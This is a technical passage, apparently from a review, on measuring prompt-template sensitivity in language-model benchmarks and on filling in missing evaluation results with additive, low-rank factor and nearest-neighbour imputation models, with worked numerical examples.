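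Held-out log-loss tests the same thing by prediction. The evaluator hides some known cells, fits an additive model and a more flexible one to the rest, and scores each on the hidden cells by the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. In the example, the additive model scores 0.673 and the true probabilities score 0.587. A flexible model that finds the two kinds of question will approach 0.587. If the interaction has no pattern, no model can beat 0.673 using single runs of other cells, however large the interaction is. Repeated runs are therefore needed to measure the total interaction, and residual correlations and held-out log-loss show how much of it could help fill in a missing cell.

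### Do templates keep their order across subjects and models?

The MMLU data that Polo and colleagues collected from 15 models and 100 templates allow a rougher check. If one additive model described all of MMLU, every subject would rank the templates in the same order, apart from noise. Polo and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which for m rankings of n templates is

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2n(n^2-1)}.$$

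S is the sum of the squared differences between each template's rank total and the average total. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they have no overall agreement. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$.

With the 57 subjects as rankers, Gemma-7B-it had the highest W, 0.45, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44 between subjects. Mistral-7B-v0.1 came next with 0.35. The median over the 15 models was 0.15, an average correlation of 0.13, and the lowest was 0.06, for Flan-T5-XXL. For most models, then, knowing which templates do well in one subject helps little in predicting which will do well in another.

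This doesn't show that templates suit particular subjects. Chance alone could produce even the typical gap of around 10 points between the best and worst templates within a subject. Suppose the variance p(1−p) averages 0.1 across questions, as it would if the probability p of a correct answer were about 0.9, and results vary independently from cell to cell. A template's average score over 250 questions then has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best and worst of 100 equally good templates will differ by about 10. Over all 14,000 questions, the gap would shrink to little more than 1 point. Polo and colleagues did find relatively small gaps over all of MMLU, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model with every template.

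Low agreement can therefore come from real differences between subjects, from many unrelated changes in single cells, or both. PromptEval avoids part of the problem by fitting each subject separately, so it doesn't assume that algebra and history share template effects. But agreement between subjects can't show whether the model is additive within a subject.

The comparison across models is more discouraging. For the 15 models' rankings of the templates within a subject, the highest W was around 0.25, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2 between two models. Borrowing template effects from models already tested, to save runs, would therefore predict a new model's effects poorly. Even in the subject with the highest W, the average ranking from 14 models would correlate at about 0.39 with the fifteenth model's ranking and explain 15% of its variance, and it would explain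 less in other subjects.

Later studies also found that much of a template's effect depends on the model. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) released 250 million outputs from small open models on 7,800 multiple-choice questions, each presented in more than 6,500 ways. The versions differed in wording, option order, option labels, the separators between options, and the number of worked examples. OLMoE did best when Greek letters labelled the options, but Mistral did better with two other kinds of label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra punctuation, paraphrases and other changes that keep a question's meaning. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

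Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge four models using 100 different grading templates. The same templates tended to raise or lower the scores of all four models, which is plausible because the same judge read every template. Template effects seem to carry over less well to a new judge than to new material. In a safety benchmark with three judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score to template wording alone, but 12.4% to combinations of template and judge.

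### How large is the question-by-template term?

Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers into variance between questions and variance within questions. The first is measured after averaging over all versions of each question, and the second arises when a model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. They tested eight models on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Variance within questions made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It exceeded half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

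Besides interaction, this share includes the general effect of each change, such as a typo that lowers accuracy on all questions, and the noise between runs. The general effects can explain only a small part of it. In the multiple-choice results without worked examples, the widest average range within any group of changes was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers padded the prompt with extra characters. A range of that size can produce a variance of at most 0.012, which is about 5% of the total variance of the answers at 60% accuracy (0.24). Most of the variance within questions must come from changes that affect some questions and not others, or from noise.

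Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so it is unclear how much of their figure is noise. They call it an upper bound on the effect of the changes themselves. The 50-sample data showed that noise alone can exceed half of the variance when a model samples long answers. The noise was probably smaller here, because the multiple-choice prompts asked only for a letter and Claude ran at temperature zero, which removes most random variation.

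Messing's MMLU experiment had the repeated runs that *Brittlebench* lacked. It used 200 questions, four templates, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs per combination, for 57,600 runs in all. Answers were scored against the official key. Differences between questions within subject categories accounted for 72.2% of the variance, while the three terms involving templates together accounted for only 2.7%. When Messing refitted the statistical model on the log-odds scale, the template terms' share rose to 6.1%.

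Messing's percentages do not necessarily contradict the figure of one half, because they refer to the variance of the overall average, while Romanou and colleagues describe single answers. An interaction specific to one question and one template largely averages out over 200 questions and four templates. Question difficulty is averaged over only the 200 questions, so the interaction's variance shrinks four times as much. Even if the whole 2.7% came from the question-by-template term, the variance of this term in a single cell would be up to 15% of that of question difficulty. This is much less than the *Brittlebench* figure might suggest, but it is not negligible for predicting individual cells.

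The four templates were also similar, because Messing required them to keep the same task, answer format and style of reasoning. Their accuracies ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. With so few templates, the variance of their general effects is hard to estimate. For example, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings by language models, used four prompts and five runs per cell and estimated the prompt variance at 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

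### Effects that come from marking the answers

A template can also change the recorded result without changing the model's ability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. Where automatic marking rules existed, the team marked the answers both with these rules and with a language model that compared each answer's meaning with the reference answer.

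For the multiple-choice tests, the automatic rule compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model marked Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the automatic rules already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave similarly stable results.

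Marking errors can create an interaction on the log-odds scale even if they affect all questions equally. Suppose a template causes the marking software to reject half of the right answers. A question with a 95% chance of being marked right drops to 47.5%, a fall of 3.0 in log-odds, while a question with a 50% chance drops to 25%, a fall of 1.1. The double difference is 1.9, although the model answers both questions as well as before. Messing found an extreme case with a fifth template. It did not ask for a letter, and many responses were therefore cut off before they gave an answer. Counting these responses as wrong would have raised the template-related share from 2.7% to 70%.

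Better marking does not remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right with every template or wrong with every template. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness is reasonable for average accuracy, but the model got nearly half of the GPQA questions right with some templates and wrong with others.

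Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, which can be converted to the scale used for *Brittlebench*. With 12 templates, the share of variance within questions is $(1-\kappa)\times 11/12$. This share is 19% for SimpleQA and 30% for GPQA, with the other four benchmarks in between. The models always chose their most likely words, so little of this variance should be noise between runs. These shares are well below the one half found for most open models in *Brittlebench*, but *Brittlebench* included typos and deleted words, while Hua and colleagues used only fluent rewordings.

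The variation is also concentrated in some of the questions. Habba and colleagues found questions that a model answered correctly in every version, and others that it always got wrong. Templates make no visible difference on these questions, so a missing cell is easy to fill in once a few results are known. An interaction can show up only in questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others.

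Habba and colleagues also tested whether the features of a template act separately from each other. Choosing the best wording, separator and other features one at a time worked about as well as a linear regression on all of them. But Romanou and colleagues found that two changes together could lower Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%, far more than either alone, and that the order of the changes mattered. Even if features did act separately from each other, templates and questions might not, because the same template could still help on one question and hurt on another.

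Interactions with questions are easier to find when the rows are models or reasoning methods instead of templates. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) splits the variance of repeated runs and lists these interactions among the largest components, along with question difficulty and interactions between benchmarks and the models or methods. Differences in overall score between reruns accounted for only 1.2% of the variance for reasoning methods and 0.6% for models. Individual cells can still be noisy, because a changed answer on a single question counts toward the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total in both cases.

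## How close to low rank are language models' results?

Factor models can represent the interactions that an additive model leaves out. The number of factors needed depends heavily on the table. About two seem to be enough for benchmark averages, while predictions of single answers keep improving up to about 16 factors.

### From one number per row to several

Let $M_{ij}$ again be the log-odds that row i gives a right answer to question j. The Rasch model sets it to $\theta_i-\beta_j$. The two-parameter model of item response theory gives each question a second number:

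$$M_{ij}=a_j\theta_i+b_j.$$

Here $b_j$ is the question's easiness, and $a_j$, its discrimination, determines how strongly the chance of a correct answer depends on the row effect. If $a_j$ is 0, every model has the same chance of answering correctly. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* requires $a_j$ to be zero or more, so a better model never has a lower chance than a worse one.

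That requirement rules out crossovers, such as the earlier example in which template A had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 on two questions and template B had 0.4 and 0.8. A more general model can represent them. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, use r factors:

$$M_{ij}=\zeta_j+\sum_{k=1}^{r}x_{ik}\,y_{jk}.$$

A model with one factor can produce the crossover. If both questions have an easiness ζ of 0.49, templates A and B have factor values of 1 and −1, and the questions have loadings of 0.9 and −0.9, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41 for template A and −0.41 and 1.39 for template B. These correspond to the required probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.4. The two-parameter model fails here only because it does not allow negative loadings.

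Another version keeps the additive effects and uses factors only for the remainder:

$$M_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+b_j+\sum_{k=1}^{R}u_{ik}\,v_{jk}.$$

This is a model with R + 1 factors in which one factor has the same value for every question. Its advantage is that when a row has few known cells, the fitting algorithm can pull that row's u values towards zero and fall back on the additive prediction.

| Model | Numbers per row | Numbers per question | Rank of the log-odds after centring |
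|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| r factors | r | r + 1 | r |
| Additive plus R factors | R + 1 | R + 1 | R + 1 |

Before counting factors, analysts usually centre the results by subtracting each column's average, to remove differences in how easy the questions are. Centring lowers the rank of the two-parameter model from 2 to 1, so a rank of 2 after centring implies one more factor than that model has.

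*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a three-way table of models, questions and raters (people or automatic judges). For each factor, the model, the question and the rater each have a number. Multiplying the three numbers for each factor and adding up the products gives the value of a cell. All raters share the same model and question factors but weight them differently. The plentiful automatic ratings can therefore determine most of the numbers, and a small set of human ratings is needed only for the human weights and the cut-offs between rating categories. Prompt templates could take the place of raters as the third dimension, so that each template changes the weight of each factor.

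### How algorithms find the factors

The natural criterion for right-or-wrong results is the log-likelihood used for the Rasch model, with $M_{ij}$ computed from the factors. If the question factors were known, finding the row factors would be ordinary logistic regression. When both are unknown, the criterion can have several local optima, so the algorithm has to improve a starting guess step by step.

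*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* turns each step into a least-squares problem. The algorithm replaces every known result with a working value,

$$z_{ij}=M_{ij}+4\,(Y_{ij}-p_{ij}),$$

where $M_{ij}$ and $p_{ij}$ are the current log-odds and probability. It then moves the factors closer to these values and repeats. If the current log-odds are 2, a right answer gives a working value of 2.5 and a wrong one gives −1.5, so surprising results have the largest influence. The factor 4 comes from the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4 and ensures that no step makes the fit worse. On six tables with 2,211 models and between 541 and 12,032 questions, this was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competing program.

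Huang and Gu use gradient descent, which changes all the factors slightly in the direction that most improves the likelihood. They prove that it reaches accurate estimates if it starts close enough to the truth. Their starting procedure accounts for the shape of the sigmoid, because the sigmoid usually raises the rank and so makes a low-rank fit to the raw zeros and ones an unsuitable start.

They also derive the uncertainty of each row's factors. For large tables, the covariance matrix of the estimates for row i is approximately

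$$\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{known}}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,y_jy_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

With a single factor equal to 1 for every question, this is the row's term in the Rasch variance formula. With several factors, the known questions must also differ in their y values. Arithmetic questions alone provide little information about a model's other factors, however many it has answered. Huang and Gu simulated tables with 2,000 rows, 1,500 columns and two factors, and computed 95% bands meant to cover the log-odds of all missing cells at once. The average band was 2.9 wide when half the cells were known and 7.5 wide when a tenth were known. A band 7.5 wide and centred on zero runs from a probability of 2% to 98%. With a tenth of the cells known, the bands covered all the missing cells in only 79.5% of the simulations.

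For numerical scores, researchers often use the singular value decomposition. This splits a table into components, each made of one list of row numbers multiplied by one list of column numbers, and orders them by how much of the table they explain. Adding up the first r components gives the closest table of rank r. The decomposition requires a full table, so Soft-Impute, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos use it, alternates between filling and fitting:

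1. Put a guess in each missing cell.
2. Compute the closest table of rank r.
3. Replace the guesses with that table's values, restore the known cells, and repeat until the values settle.

Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?). In a table of rank 1, the second row must be twice the first, so the missing value is 4. If the initial guess is 0, the first three rounds give estimates of 0.97, 1.48 and 1.82, and later rounds approach 4.

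Alternating least squares avoids the guesses. It holds the column factors fixed, finds each row's factors by regression on that row's known cells, then holds the row factors fixed and does the same for the columns. With one factor, the row update is

$$u_i=\frac{\sum_j v_j e_{ij}}{\lambda+\sum_j v_j^2},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is what the additive effects leave unexplained in a known cell. The constant λ pulls $u_i$ towards zero, most strongly in rows with few known cells.

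Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log-odds, standardises each benchmark to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and represents a model by its average standardised score plus two factors. Converting back gives each benchmark its own intercept and slope. The full predictor is therefore a two-parameter model plus two factors, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe it as rank 2.

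### Benchmark averages

Earlier studies that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite found one to three factors. In one of these studies, a single factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, is much larger and emptier. They hid some known scores, completed the table with Soft-Impute at different ranks, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2 for both raw scores and log-odds, and rose at higher ranks.

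Predicting a hidden model's scores could be too easy if a close relative stays in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one separately from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best for log-odds, while for raw scores the errors for ranks 1 to 3 were too close to separate. They conclude that near-duplicates do not explain the result, because no sibling of a target remained in the data. But by their list of release dates, Claude Opus 4.5 was old enough to stay in when they predicted Opus 4.6, so this conclusion is too strong. In a separate, more reassuring test, removing all models from the target's company did not change the error significantly at their 1% threshold, although one of the two p-values was 0.011.

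Their other evidence comes from small, complete parts of the table. They centred each benchmark's scores and computed how much of the variance the first components explain.

| Models | Benchmarks | Most components possible | Explained by the first | Explained by the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

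These tables are so small that even if a 7-by-10 one contained only noise, its first two components would explain about 60% of the variance. The observed 95% is well above that, so a dominant common factor is real, at least for these widely tested models. But seven models can't reveal a factor that distinguishes a few unusual models among 84, or benchmarks that few developers report.

Correlations between benchmarks are even less reliable here. The typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its best match, but pairs were included if they shared as few as five models. If a benchmark were compared with 100 unrelated benchmarks, sharing five models with each, the strongest correlation would exceed 0.97 in absolute value about half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about such correlations, including one of 0.99 between an office-work benchmark and a web-search benchmark, based on five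 leading models.

When the table is completed at rank 2, all 133 benchmarks have the same sign on the main factor, with fairly similar weights. Models' values on this factor correlate at 0.89 with their average standardised scores. The completed table partly reflects the method used to fill it in, but 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with the factor when only the known scores are used. The second factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. It does not order models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it.

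### Single answers

Fisch and colleagues analysed five tables of scores on individual questions or tasks. They report that 16 or fewer components explain more than half of the variance in each table, and they describe this as low effective rank. The result means little for two of the tables because they include so few systems. The table for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, has only 12 systems, so 12 components explain all of the variance. The table for attributed question answering has 21, and 16 components explain at least 76% of the variance in any table with 21 systems, even pure noise. The result is more informative for MMLU, where the table has 108 models and 16 components would explain only about 17% of the variance if the scores were pure noise.

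Fisch and colleagues don't mention centring, which matters here too. In an uncentred table of zeros and ones where 60% of the answers are right, one component that gives every cell the same value already accounts for 60% of the sum of squares.

A better test is how well different ranks predict answers that the algorithm has not seen. CollabEval's confidence intervals for a model's accuracy become narrower as the predictions improve, and Fisch and colleagues report the narrowing for several ranks when half of a new model's answers are known. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers, the formula for their variance implies that the width shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2/2}$. One can therefore work out ρ², the share of variance predicted. For MMLU this gives approximately:

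| Highest rank | Narrowing of the interval | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 22% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 31% |
| 8 | 9.5% | 36% |
| 16 | 10.6% | 40% |
| 32 | 10.8% | 41% |

Two components predict only about half of what 16 can. Unlike explained variance, this measure doesn't rise just because extra components fit the noise, so the MMLU table must have some structure beyond rank 2. However, the algorithm raises the rank after each round of filling, so the rank-1 version gets one round and the rank-32 version gets six. The extra rounds may account for part of the gain.

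Some of the extra components may also come from fitting raw zeros and ones, as Fisch and colleagues do, because the sigmoid can turn a single factor into many components. If that were the main cause, a two-parameter model of the log-odds with one factor should do about as well as the model with many components. On MMLU, the two-parameter model narrowed the interval by only 1.7%, although this could also be because it was poorly fitted.

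Huang and Gu fitted a three-factor logistic model to a complete table of results for 5,055 language models on 858 questions. The questions come from Metabench, a selection of informative questions from six older benchmarks. One factor is strongest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Another is strongest for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. The third is strongest for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

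Huang and Gu's three-factor model does not contradict the MMLU result. They chose three factors because the structure stayed stable and interpretable when they split the data at random, not because a fourth factor failed to improve predictions. Their factors also mostly separate benchmarks from each other, so they provide little evidence about how many factors a single benchmark needs. Even with 858 answers per model, the factor scores remained uncertain. For the five leading models on each factor, every 95% interval for rank included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

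### Why averages look simpler

Averaging over many questions shrinks the variation that is specific to single questions. Suppose differences in general ability give models' accuracies a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01, and the remaining variation around each question's average has a variance of 0.15 and is independent from answer to answer. General ability then explains 0.01/0.16, or 6%, of the variance of single answers. If the same models' answers to the same questions are averaged in groups of 250, the remaining variance shrinks to 0.0006, and general ability explains 94%.

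Averaging can also hide interactions that have a pattern. If a model does 10 points better than expected on algebra and 10 points worse on history, its average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of algebra and history questions will be as expected. A factor analysis of benchmark scores can therefore find only factors that reflect differences between whole benchmarks.

In a table of single answers, the variation specific to each cell has full rank, whether it comes from run-to-run noise or from interactions that cannot be predicted from other cells. Suppose one factor explains 40% of the variance after centring and independent variation makes up the other 60%. In a table of 100 models and a very large number of questions, the independent part spreads almost evenly over 99 components, at about 0.6% each. The first component then explains 40.6%, and it takes 16 more to pass 50%, even though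 one factor determines all the predictable variation. A count of 16 components at the 50% mark is therefore compatible with a single factor. On MMLU, the improvement in predicting unseen answers is stronger evidence for additional factors than the component count.

Near-duplicate models have the opposite effect. After centring, a table of ten equally variable models with nothing in common has nine components that each explain 11% of the variance. If we add copies until two of the models appear 46 times each, the table has 100 rows, and its first component, the difference between the two copied models, explains 80%. The other eight models are as hard to describe as before, but they now account for a small part of the total variance.

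Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduced this problem by keeping one setting per model and one version per benchmark family, though their data still include several years of the same mathematics competitions. The Metabench data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned variants of the same base models. Such families can also make higher ranks useful for prediction, because an extra component may describe what models in one family share.

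None of these tables has prompt templates as rows, and a general factor should be much weaker in one that did. Polo and colleagues typically found a 10-point gap between the best and worst MMLU templates, which corresponds to a variance in accuracy across templates of about 0.0004. If the variance across templates within a question is around 0.1, general template quality explains at most 0.4% of it. To do much better than the question averages in such a table, a factor model would have to find interactions, such as a group of questions that suits one answer format.

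### Different criteria choose different ranks

Explained variance always rises with the number of components, so any cut-off is a convention. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report how many components are needed to explain 90% of the variance, while Fisch and colleagues use 50%. A few components can reach a high threshold only if little of the variation is specific to single cells.

Held-out error can rise again, because each extra factor adds one number per row and one per column that the algorithm must estimate. If a row has n known cells, a column has m, and the variance left unexplained is v, the estimation error for one extra factor adds roughly

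$$v\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

to the squared error of a prediction. The table of 84 models has on average 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark. If two factors leave 10% of the variance, a third adds an error of about 0.8%. A real factor that explains 0.5% of the variance would therefore make the predictions worse, and it could become useful once the table has more scores. The lowest error at rank 2 shows how many factors these data can support, which may be fewer than the models' abilities have.

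The apparent rank also depends on how error is measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the median error because a few very large errors would dominate an average. But a factor that greatly improves the predictions for a tenth of the cells would hardly change the median.

Even for one table and one measure, the best rank depends on the algorithm. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared prediction methods, they selected the ranks of two factor methods from 1, 2, 3 and 5 by error on held-out scores. For a method that allows only non-negative factors, they most often selected rank 1 on all seven score scales they tried. For another, which has no separate model and benchmark effects, they selected 3 or 5. Both methods were less accurate than BenchPress, which uses two factors. The team kept BenchPress at two factors when they repeated the comparison on a larger table in August 2026, so the good result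 there did not test whether a third would help.

Interpretability is a separate criterion from predictive accuracy, because many different sets of factors can give the same predictions. With two or more factors, one can rotate the row factors and the question factors together without changing any predicted cell. Huang and Gu used Varimax, a standard rotation that tends to produce factors involving few questions each. This makes the factors easier to name and is partly why theirs match benchmarks so neatly. A factor that nobody can name, such as a habit shared by one family of models, may still improve the predictions.

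If the purpose is to fill in missing cells, the held-out cells should resemble the missing ones. Maia Polo and colleagues have a three-way table with many automatic ratings but few human ones. They want to predict human ratings, so they choose the number of factors by testing predictions on held-out human ratings.

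## How does nearest-neighbour imputation work, and what does it need from a factor structure?

Nearest-neighbour methods fill a missing cell without estimating any factors. They measure the distance between rows or columns, then average the close ones. Chin and colleagues show that the common versions differ only in how they do these two steps. A factor structure explains why rows that agree on the known columns should also agree on the missing one. If there are few factors, it also makes similar rows more likely to exist.

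### Copying from rows, from columns, or from both

Suppose template i's result on question j is missing. The row version works as follows:

1. Take every other template k that has a known result on question j.
2. Find the set $O_{ik}$ of other questions for which both templates have known results. Its size is the overlap.
3. Compute the average squared difference on those questions,

$$\hat d(i,k)=\frac{1}{|O_{ik}|}\sum_{c\in O_{ik}}(Y_{ic}-Y_{kc})^2.$$

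4. Keep the templates whose distance is below a threshold, and average their results on question j.

The column version swaps the roles. It finds questions on which the templates had similar results, and averages template i's own results on them.

Two-sided nearest-neighbour imputation searches for both rows and columns similar to those of the target cell. *Two-Sided Nearest Neighbors* (Sadhukhan, Paul and Dwivedi, 2024) estimates the target by averaging all the known cells where these rows and columns cross, with the target's own row and column included.

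The doubly robust version of Dwivedi, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly robust nearest neighbors in factor models*, uses the same cells differently. For each similar row k and similar column c, it computes

$$Y_{ic}+Y_{kj}-Y_{kc},$$

and then averages these values. The calculation starts from template i's result on a similar question, then corrects it by the difference between the two questions under a similar template.

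The three-by-three table of log-odds from the first section shows the difference. Suppose the cell for template C and the hard question, whose true value is −2, is missing. The nearest row is template B, and the nearest column is the medium question.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Row | B on the hard question | −1 |
| Column | C on the medium question | −1 |
| Two-sided | average of −1, −1 and 0 | −0.67 |
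| Doubly robust | −1 + (−1) − 0 | −2 |

Template C is the worst template and the hard question is the most difficult one, so every neighbour is a better template or an easier question. Plain averages of the neighbours' results are therefore too high. The same error occurs near the edges of the range in larger tables, though closer neighbours make it smaller.

The three-cell formula is older than the doubly robust method. Lee, Li and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Blind Regression via Nearest Neighbors under Latent Variable Models* from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a smooth function as a straight line over short distances. Their row version measures the distance between two rows by the variance of their differences rather than their average square, and adds the average difference to the copied value. Template B is 1 above template C on both known questions, so the variance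 is zero and the estimate is −1 − 1 = −2. Template A is 2 above template C on both and gives the same estimate. Two templates can therefore be neighbours even if one is much better than the other.

### Why rows that agree should keep agreeing

Write each known result as a true value plus noise, $Y_{ij}=M_{ij}+e_{ij}$. Suppose the noise is independent between cells, averages zero and has the same variance σ² everywhere. For rows i and k, the expected squared difference in column c is then

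$$E\,(Y_{ic}-Y_{kc})^2=(M_{ic}-M_{kc})^2+2\sigma^2,$$

because each of the two rows contributes σ². Now suppose the true values follow a factor model, $M_{ic}=u_i^\top v_c$. Averaging over the shared columns gives

$$E\,\hat d(i,k)=(u_i-u_k)^\top\,\Sigma\,(u_i-u_k)+2\sigma^2,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{|O_{ik}|}\sum_{c\in O_{ik}}v_cv_c^\top.$$

The distance thus measures the gap between the two rows' factors, weighted by how the columns vary, plus a term that is the same for every pair. With enough shared columns, the nearest rows are those with the smallest weighted gaps. If row k's true value replaces row i's in column j, the error is $(u_i-u_k)^\top v_j$, which cannot exceed the length of the factor gap times the length of $v_j$. Rows with nearly equal factors are therefore good sources for every column, including columns not used in the comparison.

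Nearest-neighbour imputation can pick the wrong neighbour when most of the shared questions measure one factor and the missing question measures another. Suppose one factor is skill at algebra and the other is skill at history, and the shared questions are 95 on algebra, with $v=(1,0)$, and five on history, with $v=(0,1)$. The target model has factors (1, 1), model P has (1, −1) and model Q has (1.6, 1). Without the noise term, P's distance from the target is 0.05 × 2² = 0.20, and Q's is 0.95 × 0.6² = 0.34. P is therefore the nearer neighbour, but on a missing history question it differs from the target by 2, while Q matches the target exactly. With equal numbers of algebra and history questions, the distances would be 2.00 for P and 0.18 for Q.

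If none of the shared questions were on history, P would be indistinguishable from the target. *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (Dwivedi, Tian and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by assuming that the columns vary by at least some positive amount λ in every factor direction. The squared factor gap is then at most the noise-free distance divided by λ. In the example λ is 0.05, so a distance of 0.20 allows a squared gap of up to 4, which is P's actual squared gap.

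The argument holds when the true value is any smooth function of a row factor and a column factor, not only the product form, because rows with similar factors then have similar true values in every column. The evaluator does not need to know the function or the number of factors.

Even that is more than necessary if only the average error over a whole row matters. If the shared columns are a random sample of all the columns, two rows that are close on them will usually be close on average across the other columns, whatever produced the table. Accordingly, *Adaptively-weighted Nearest Neighbors for Matrix Completion* (Sadhukhan, Paul and Dwivedi, 2025) proves an error bound that assumes no structure in the true values. But the bound is small only if the table contains close rows, and a small number of factors is one reason to expect them.

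### Enough overlap and enough neighbours

If an evaluator runs each cell with probability p, two rows have results in common for about p² of the columns. With 250 questions and a tenth of the cells known, two rows share about 2.5 questions. Even the largest budget that Polo and colleagues tried for PromptEval, 16 runs per template, leaves two templates with about one question in common. That is too few to find similar rows, but a Rasch model can still link templates through chains of questions.

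A small overlap also makes unrelated rows look similar by chance. With 10 shared columns and normally distributed noise, the distance between two rows that are identical apart from noise averages 2σ², with a standard deviation of 0.9σ². An evaluator who searches hundreds of rows for the smallest distance will therefore find some that are close only by chance. Lee and colleagues ignore pairs whose overlap is below a fixed minimum for this reason. Their proof that the error shrinks to zero requires the fraction of known entries in a table with n columns to stay above roughly $1/\sqrt n$, which is 6% for 250 columns. At that fraction, two rows share one column on average, so in practice the fraction must be well above it.

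They conclude that row neighbours suit wide tables and column neighbours suit tall ones. The Metabench table has 5,055 models as rows and 858 questions as columns. If a tenth of its cells were known at random, two questions would both have results for about 51 models, but two models would both have results for only about nine questions. The layout of the missing cells also matters. If the older models have complete rows and a new model has answered 25 questions, the new model can be compared with every older one on all 25.

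Close neighbours must also exist. Suppose the rows' factors are spread evenly over a square, cube or higher-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a neighbour is any row within a distance of 0.1. Ignoring the edges, the expected number of neighbours is:

| Rows | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,055 | 159 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

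The data that Polo and colleagues collected cover fifteen models. Finding five neighbours for one of them in two dimensions would require a radius of about 0.33, a third of the whole range. Each added factor multiplies the number of rows needed, so a table can be low rank and still contain no useful neighbours.

An even spread is the pessimistic case. If the rows fall into M distinct types, each of N rows has about N/M exact matches, regardless of the number of factors. For T columns, Dwivedi, Tian and colleagues show that the squared error of row neighbours is then of order

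$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{M}{N}.$$

The first term comes from judging similarity on a limited number of noisy columns, and the second from averaging over a limited number of matches. Families of fine-tuned models are close to this case. They inflate the apparent importance of a few factors, as the previous section explained. Their members still make good neighbours for each other, though the first model of a new family has no relatives to match.

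A table can be too small for row neighbours or column neighbours alone to help. In the two-sided paper, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimated 37 people's step counts after each of 210 moments when an app could have sent them a reminder. Row neighbours and column neighbours did no better than averaging over everyone or over all moments. Only the two-sided version clearly beat those averages, because it can draw on many more cells.

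### What the doubly robust estimate gains and costs

Without noise, the error of the three-cell formula is

$$M_{ij}-(M_{ic}+M_{kj}-M_{kc})=(M_{ij}-M_{ic})-(M_{kj}-M_{kc}).$$

The right-hand side is the double difference D used earlier to test whether templates and questions act separately. In an additive table, D is zero in every block, so the estimate is exact whichever row and column serve as neighbours, even if they are nothing like the target. In that case, the formula is another way to use the additive model.

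If the table follows a factor model instead, the error becomes

$$(u_i-u_k)^\top(v_j-v_c).$$

The error of the doubly robust estimate is the product of the row gap and the column gap. With one factor, suppose the target row and column both have the value 1, the similar row has 0.9 and the similar column has 0.8. The true cell is 1. The row estimate is 0.9, an error of 0.1, and the column estimate is 0.8, an error of 0.2. The doubly robust estimate is 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.98, an error of 0.02. The method is called "doubly robust" because the product is small if either gap is small, so it needs good rows or good columns, but not both.

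The price is more noise. With K similar rows, L similar columns and every cell between them known, the noise variance of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1K+\frac1L+\frac1{KL}\right).$$

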